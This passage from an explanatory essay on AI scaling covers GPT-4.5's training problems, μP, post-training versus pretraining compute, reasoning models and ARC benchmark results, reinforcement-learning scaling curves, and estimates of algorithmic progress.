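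One fault caused a crash every hundred or thousand steps. The engineers listed possible causes and voted on them, and the right one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in the summation function of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library. OpenAI mostly ran its own code but used PyTorch for some minor operations, and its run happened to use a part of the library that few others used. When an engineer fixed the bug, several other faults with apparently different symptoms disappeared too.

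These problems lie outside the training recipe in the strict sense. A summation bug does not change how the loss should depend on compute, and once the system worked properly, learning continued as before. The engineers' account therefore supports the engineering claim that each large step exposes weaknesses in the computers and software that smaller runs did not.

Other remarks come closer to the recipe claim. The team said different parts of its machine-learning work had scaled in surprising ways. Some changes it made during the run also improved performance more than expected, so the original plan was not the best one available. But the engineers did not name the parts or the changes, and OpenAI has not published a run of GPT-4's recipe at the new scale for comparison.

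The team also struggled to tell a failing run from a healthy one. The engineers spent much of their time watching the loss curve, and one compared reading its noisy signals to reading tea leaves. About half the time, something that looked very bad turned out to be harmless.

For another tenfold step, Tootoonchian wanted fault tolerance built into the system, so that a broken chip or network link would not interrupt the whole run. He said the old system was already at the limit of what his team could manage. Another engineer doubted that all parts of a future run on ten million chips would need to communicate constantly.

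The researchers were more concerned about data. One said that a transformer makes spectacular use of its data, but there is "a ceiling to how deep of an insight" it can gain. Researchers had spent decades improving how deep learning uses compute, and the team expected similar work on data, with gains of "10% here, 20% there" adding up over time. About seven gains of 10%, or four of 20%, would double the value of the same text. A tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.2 times the text, and making up for that much text would take about twelve of the smaller gains or between six and seven of the larger ones. The researchers were describing the input claim, and they thought ordinary research could deliver the gains needed.

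### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers cannot search for the best learning rate by training a model like GPT-4.5 several times. Maximal update parametrization (μP) lets them search on a small model and use the result on a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI showed how to do this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They included Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

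The method addresses a problem with adding many numbers. Each unit in a network layer multiplies its n inputs by n parameters and adds the results, where n is the layer's width. The parameters are random before training, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. If each parameter is typically about 1/√n in size, the size of the sum stays near 1 at any width.

An update during training moves the parameters in a coordinated way, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, the most common optimiser, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η. If the inputs are about 1 in size, the result is:

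change in the unit's output ≈ n × η

In a layer 1,000 wide, a learning rate of 0.001 can change the output by about 1, which is as large as the output. In a layer 10,000 wide, the same rate can change it by about 10, and training is likely to become unstable. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 brings the change back to about 1.

Under μP, the learning rate for the inner layers shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The rate for token embeddings stays the same, because looking up a token's list of numbers does not involve adding over the width. The method also scales down the output layer and adjusts the calculation that compares tokens with one another. Lowering every rate would keep the network stable, but some layers would learn less and less as it grew wider. "Maximal update" means that every layer learns as much as it can without becoming unstable.

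Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. Tuning took only 7% of the compute needed to pretrain the larger model, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 version of the same size.

The theory mainly covers width. Transferring settings to deeper networks, larger batches or longer runs relies more on experiment, and settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, do not transfer reliably. This matters more when text is scarce, since Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. Another approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a formula to them. Marin's Delphi series also chose its settings with a rule fixed in advance, and its loss forecast held over a 300-fold increase in compute.

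Whether such a rule counts as a new innovation depends on what the recipe includes. The same rule produces a different learning rate at each step. Yang and colleagues had to invent μP once, and a developer can then apply it to a wider network by changing one number in a formula, so it makes little sense to call each use another innovation. If the recipe includes the rule, the same recipe can cover several tenfold increases. That is compatible with Hassabis's remark that hyperparameters must change with size.

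A rule can still fail beyond the range researchers have checked, or leave out something that matters only in a large run. Such failures may explain the surprises in GPT-4.5's training. OpenAI has not disclosed how it set the model's hyperparameters, so the run cannot serve as a test of μP.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Continuing the pattern of hundredfold steps would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. This comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from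 about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The explanation depends on post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods could match the old performance with a tenth of the pretraining, which would cost $20 million, and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than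 xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which it puts at roughly $500 million.

This does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough suitable training data. A larger model takes longer to attempt each practice problem, which slows every experiment. OpenAI also had strong reasons to release a smaller model sooner, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

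If this account is right, OpenAI's choice is evidence for a limited version of the returns claim. More pretraining would probably have helped, but spending the same money another way helped more.

Other companies also held back on scale. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat the leading models from other companies. Meta trained it with its own data and methods, so its results are poor evidence of what other companies would have achieved with the same compute.

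Epoch AI expected the advantage of post-training to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget, two such increases would make the two budgets equal, and tripling either would then cost the same. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good pretraining text or practice problems could make further growth harder than it expected.

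## Reasoning models and reinforcement learning at scale

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. The post-training methods that came from these models probably let OpenAI build GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. With reasoning models, laboratories could increase reinforcement learning compute and inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers, as well as pretraining compute.

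### How a model learns to reason

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a single correct result. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Each attempt contains up to 12,288 tokens of working, followed by a solution of up to 2,048 tokens, and a program rewards the attempt according to its answer. For each problem, the algorithm compares every attempt's reward with the average of the 16. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable.

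Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore only works if pretraining has produced a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

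The reward depends only on the answer, so nobody has to write good reasoning for the model to copy. Training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to a correct answer, including checking a result or abandoning a bad approach.

Writing out its working helps a language model because the model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model that answers immediately has to solve the whole problem with the calculation for very few tokens. Writing down intermediate results lets it read them back and build on them, but 30 times as many tokens take roughly 30 times the inference compute. Another way to use inference compute is to attempt the same question many times and choose among the answers.

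### Chollet's argument and the ARC puzzles

Larger base models scored barely higher than smaller ones on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 and that is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires more knowledge than basic geometry and the idea of an object. Two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

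ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. By the compute estimates given earlier, GPT-4.5 used roughly 700 times the compute of GPT-3, so nearly three tenfold increases in compute added about ten percentage points. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had already solved about 20% of a private test set in 2020.

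Chollet's explanation is that a language model stores millions of small programs learned from text, then retrieves and applies the one that fits the prompt. With the right training data, a model can reach any level of skill at a familiar task this way. But solving an unfamiliar puzzle requires combining known pieces into a new program, and he argues that more pretraining adds pieces but not the ability to combine them.

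In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Using 1,024 attempts took 172 times the compute and roughly halved the share of wrong answers. Chollet suspected that o3 searched through lines of reasoning, each acting as a program written for that puzzle, but OpenAI had not disclosed how it worked. ARC Prize concluded that training bigger versions of the same architecture on more data "is not enough" and that "further progress is about new ideas".

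This result comes close to what the limits claim requires, which is an ability that barely improves over several tenfold increases in scale and then appears at modest scale under another method. The o3 model probably used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, compared with about ten times for GPT-4.5. Smaller systems showed the same pattern. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles released in 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a team from Nvidia reached 24% in the 2025 competition with a model of only 4 billion parameters. The team trained the model on artificial puzzles and kept training it during the test.

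The comparison is imperfect, however, because OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. An answer also counts only if every cell in the grid is right. A model that gets each cell of a 10-by-10 grid right 99% of the time, with independent errors, solves only 37% of such puzzles. The scores may therefore hide earlier progress in the base models.

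The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored lower. ARC Prize found that most systems that use a single chain of thought reached about 30% on ARC-AGI-1, while the released o3 scored about twice that at its medium setting. ARC Prize could not easily attribute the gap to the size of the base model. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored under 3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

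### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun objects that language models have to predict the exact next token and image generators have to produce individual pixels, including many details that don't matter. As Transformer explains, he proposes a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which compresses its input into a more abstract description and predicts that description. One part of the system would learn this way from sights, sounds and words, while another would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons to new situations.

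Together, these parts should give the system a world model, which predicts the results of an action. The system could then compare possible actions in simulation before choosing one, so it would need far less trial and error. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to extend this to abstract goals such as entering a new market. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 has moved objects it had not seen before, but the simulation so far works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

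Chollet and LeCun both think larger pretraining runs are not enough, but they disagree about what is missing. Chollet thinks the missing part can be added on top of a language model, and he regards o3 as an example. He also wants a separate program search to handle exact rules, with deep learning suggesting promising candidates. LeCun wants to replace next-token prediction, so progress by reasoning models that still predict tokens challenges his view more directly than Chollet's.

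### ARC scores since 2025

Later reasoning models closed most of the gap on both sets of puzzles. The mid-2025 scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and those for GPT-5.2 Pro come from the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The scores in the last two rows come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch statement of September 2026.

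| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (no reasoning training) | about 10% | 0% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | about 60% | under 3% |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 65.7% | 9.9% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | about 68% | about 16% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% |

The cost per puzzle also fell. The o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $4,560 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

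Some of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. A laboratory can have a model invent and solve new ARC puzzles, check the answers with a program, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it represented the puzzles' colours only as numbers, but the model's reasoning named the correct colours, which suggests that it had seen a good deal of ARC data in training.

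ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes this kind of preparation harder. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to explore and work out the rules in order to win. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them could finish.

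Models score higher when they complete levels in fewer actions. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a strong human tester took by the number the model took, then squares the result, with a cap for models that beat the person. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level. A model that needs five times as many gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at about that point. Later levels count more toward the overall score.

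The best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

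TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. The harness had also made a large difference in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), where Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

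A lack of memory therefore explains part of the apparent lack of ability, but not in every game. Before the launch, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and then tried these on the others. A specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it.

### What the scores do to the two arguments

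The narrow form of Chollet's argument has held up. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though reasoning models had nearly mastered it. Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". This does not contradict the argument, because Astra had already been through reinforcement learning and so was not a base model, even with its reasoning switched off. It could also learn from one turn to the next.

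The broader argument has held up less well. ARC Prize wrote in March 2026 that reasoning models could automate a field only if the base model knew it well and a program could check the answers exactly. It said machines that adapt very efficiently and produce major innovations were still far out of reach. Six months later, it reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, in games that were supposed to be new to it. OpenAI says the harness changes did not specifically target the benchmark, but that doesn't show whether Astra's training included similar games.

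LeCun can reply that none of this came from "just" scaling language models, because reasoning models add reinforcement learning. The claim that such models cannot learn how a new environment works is harder to defend. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. However, a grid game with a few possible actions is much simpler than a street, and it does not test whether the model could learn to drive in 50 hours.

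The meaning of a high score also depends on the test's purpose. Chollet wrote in January 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test for this kind of intelligence. He said that failing it indicated a near-total inability to adapt, while passing it revealed little about how intelligent a system was. This is consistent with his 2019 view, but it also shows why the claim about limits is so hard to refute.

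On whether every tenfold increase in scale needs an innovation, the history is more favourable to scaling than Chollet's slogan suggests. Using reinforcement learning and letting models work longer on each problem was a real change of method, but later models in the same broad family then went from under 3% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2. Their developers may have made many further undisclosed changes, but the public record does not show that each rise needed another innovation as large.

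### A scaling curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning has predictable returns as pretraining does. Their study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by a single AI chip. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on checkable mathematics problems. Every hundred steps, the team measured its pass rate, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

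R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

In an invented example, the pass rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.5. The pass rate is 33% after 1,000 hours, 45% after 4,000, 57% after 16,000 and 59.5% after 64,000. The first two fourfold increases in compute each add about 12 points, and the last adds fewer than three. Unlike the floor in a pretraining law, the ceiling depends on the method and the model, and a better method can raise it.

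The team first tested algorithm changes on a simpler baseline and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. The team then used ScaleRL to test longer attempts, larger batches, a larger model and more attempts per problem. The table gives results from both stages.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for turning rewards into updates | Raised the ceiling considerably |
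| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling; passed the 8-billion model with a sixth of its compute |
| Generating attempts continuously during updates | Much faster, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of rescaling rewards | Little difference |
| More attempts per problem, with fewer problems per batch | Little difference |

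The precision of the arithmetic mattered because one program generates the attempts and another updates the model. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the algorithm relies on the ratio of those probabilities. More precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch.

The division between ceiling and speed is less firm than it looks in the table, because a weakness that lowers the ceiling of a poor recipe can do little harm in a good one. The team also undid the choices in ScaleRL one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached almost the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. With the rest of ScaleRL in place, even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one.

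To test the curve, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long ScaleRL run and extended it to 100,000, and the measured pass rates followed the forecast closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extrapolate by factors of two and 2.8, compared with 300 for Marin's Delphi loss and at least 10,000 for GPT-4's. They also predict the rest of a run that has already begun, whereas a pretraining law can be used to predict the results of a model that hasn't been trained yet. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that covers model size, pretraining compute and reinforcement learning together.

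Reinforcement learning gives better support than pretraining did to the claim that greater scale needs new recipes. Some methods became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and some that looked best on a small budget fell behind on a large one. Small batches, for example, gave better results early but worse results later. However, ScaleRL combined existing techniques and, once assembled, ran for 100,000 GPU-hours without breaking down.

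### Whether the abilities are new

Reinforcement learning may mostly lead a model to use abilities it already has rather than give it new ones. To test this, researchers compare Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, with Pass@N, the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in N is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

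The two measures can move in opposite directions when training makes a model more reliable on some problems but less able to solve others. Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 0.5% chance of solving another, and training changes these to 90% and 0.01%. The average Pass@1 rises from 25% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model has only a 10% chance of solving the harder one. The average therefore falls from over 99% to 55%.

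Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, often found this pattern, especially in mathematics, when they trained Qwen and Gemma models. They also found the opposite on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, where training Qwen on mathematics raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The direction of the effect depended on the base model, the training problems and the test. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same training moved Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions.

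The team then compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For example, when asked to find places where one pattern occurs near another, the base model always compared the positions pair by pair, while the trained model usually used a much faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have found that method.

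Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making rare strategies more or less likely is enough to produce both patterns, without creating new strategies. If this is the main effect of reinforcement learning, the base model limits what it can bring out, and larger pretraining runs remain valuable. Khatri's larger model had a higher ceiling, which fits that account. But Cheng's main runs lasted only 200 steps, while Khatri's longest lasted more than 7,000, so Cheng's results may be weak evidence about much longer training.

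### Ord's comparison

Toby Ord, who had criticised the poor returns of pretraining, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales even worse. He first cites two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against reinforcement learning compute, and the other against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both are logarithmic and each appears to cover about a hundredfold range.

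On the inference chart, 100 times the compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, at 15 points per tenfold increase, so the same 60-point rise takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. Later figures for o3 agree fairly well, with the score on another version of the test rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

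By the same reasoning, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold helps about as much as tripling inference compute. Ord attributes the poor returns to the small amount of information in each attempt. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and be told only whether the answer was right.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it started with so little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Suppose a laboratory starts at 1% and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold several times while holding pretraining constant.

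| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

On Ord's straight line, each row adds the same 15 points, but the first step raises the total by 9% and the third multiplies it by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the row where the two amounts are equal. Ord concluded that perhaps one more cheap tenfold step remained, and that further progress from compute would come mainly from models working longer on each answer. Working longer adds to the cost of inference, which a company pays every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

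That difference also gives companies a reason to keep scaling reinforcement learning. Suppose a model's pretraining and reinforcement learning each cost one unit. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would cost nine more units. By Ord's exchange rate, the same gain could come from letting the model write three times as many tokens, which would add twice the existing cost of running it. More training is therefore cheaper if running the model costs more than 4.5 units over its lifetime. After another tenfold step, the threshold is 45 units, which far fewer models would reach.

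The slope is the weakest part of the calculation. Ord had to estimate it from charts without numbers on one axis, and most of the evidence comes from competition mathematics. He reads the reinforcement-learning line as rising from 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in compute, which is slightly more than half the slope for inference. With those figures, a rise from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute, not 10,000. This difference has little effect on the general point, but other tests could have quite different slopes.

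Another reply is that the charts describe one company's method in 2024. Khatri's results, published the same month as Ord's essay, show that a change of method can lift the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without more compute. Returns still diminish, because every curve in the study flattens near its ceiling. The inference cost of a similar ARC-AGI-1 score also fell 390-fold in one year, a much larger change than the threefold or thirtyfold increases in tokens that worry Ord, although part of the fall may reflect training on similar puzzles.

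### Whether progress sped up

If reasoning models offered a better way to improve AI, measures of ability should have risen faster after they appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this with four measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Another is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two are indices that Epoch AI built, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

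An index of this kind can compare models that took different tests because it estimates the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the models. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities to match the range of its main index. The rescaled scores are useful for comparing rates of progress, but a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in practical usefulness.

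Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the four measures, progress had accelerated. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data do not establish an exact rate or a clean break.

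WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not been training for. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a change would also have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so the speed-up may be limited to the kinds of work that suit reinforcement learning.

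Epoch AI's finding is compatible with Ord's pessimism because it measures progress over time, not per unit of compute. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. When compute grows that quickly, even a method with poor returns can produce rapid progress each year. If Ord is right, the faster trend should weaken once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, unless better methods or cheaper inference compensate.

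## How much progress came from innovation

Whether better methods can make up for poor returns to compute depends partly on how much they have contributed to progress so far. Laboratories have usually improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so researchers have to separate the two effects statistically or by training models again with old methods.

### Compute-equivalent gain

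Researchers usually compare recipes by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. If a new recipe reaches a given loss with 10²⁰ FLOP and the old one needs 3 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. Researchers often multiply the gain by the actual compute and call the result effective compute. A lab that uses ten times the compute with a recipe three times as efficient has increased its effective compute thirtyfold.

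Some innovations reduce the compute needed by a constant factor. A training recipe that is three times as efficient at every scale shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. With an exponent of 0.05, its loss is 5.3% lower than the old recipe's at any given amount of compute, which is a little less than half the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute.

Other innovations change the exponent, so their value depends on scale. Suppose an old recipe has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one has an exponent of 0.06. Both have the same loss at some starting compute, and neither has a loss floor. With x times the starting compute, the new recipe's loss is multiplied by x^(−0.06). To match it, the old recipe needs y times the starting compute, where y^(−0.05) = x^(−0.06), so y = x^1.2. The old recipe therefore needs y/x = x^0.2 times as much compute as the new one. The last column of the table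 shows an innovation that halves the compute needed at every scale.

| Compute, relative to the start | Gain from the higher exponent | Gain from the constant saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 2 |

A laboratory that compared the two innovations at the starting scale would choose the constant saving, which stays ahead until compute has grown 32 times. Below the starting scale, the recipe with the better exponent would look worse than the old recipe. At a million times the starting compute, the recipe with the better exponent reduces the compute needed by a factor of 16, though its loss is only 13% lower than the old recipe's.

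Toby Ord is pessimistic about better algorithms because he assumes that they save only a constant factor. The 2017 results of Hestness and colleagues support him but did not include transformers.

### From LSTMs to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the source of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. It begins with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. The researchers put older components back into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

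| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of internal numbers before each main operation | Rescaling afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified form of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
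| Recent learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains overstated their combined effect. When the team put four older components back at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results implied 3.43 times. Older components can work well together but badly with newer ones, so testing improvements one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Papers that introduce a method also tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it.

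Small improvements of this kind explain less than a factor of ten, so the team compared whole architectures at different scales. Before the transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The team trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers with components from about 2017, all with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

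| Architecture | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The transformer raised the scaling exponent by about a third, while later changes to the architecture hardly mattered. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM. That advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, based on the fitted exponents.

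Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the 2022 correction to the split between parameters and text, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360, though the paper's abstract gives 6,930 for the same years. The first two gains, both of which grow with scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

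The total is much less certain than the pattern. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Poor tuning can make a method look much worse than it is, as happened with transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent until other researchers found settings that removed most of the shortfall.

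The share that depends on scale could also be higher than 88%, because the team counted mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, and that gain may grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it does, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰, though these estimates differ widely.

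If most gains depend on scale, an annual rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading, because part of the measured progress may come from using one old invention at larger scale. For example, a laboratory could train a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and invent nothing. Its models would still become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If the mixture-of-experts gain stayed at a factor of 2, their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers would not change.

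### Better data and better models

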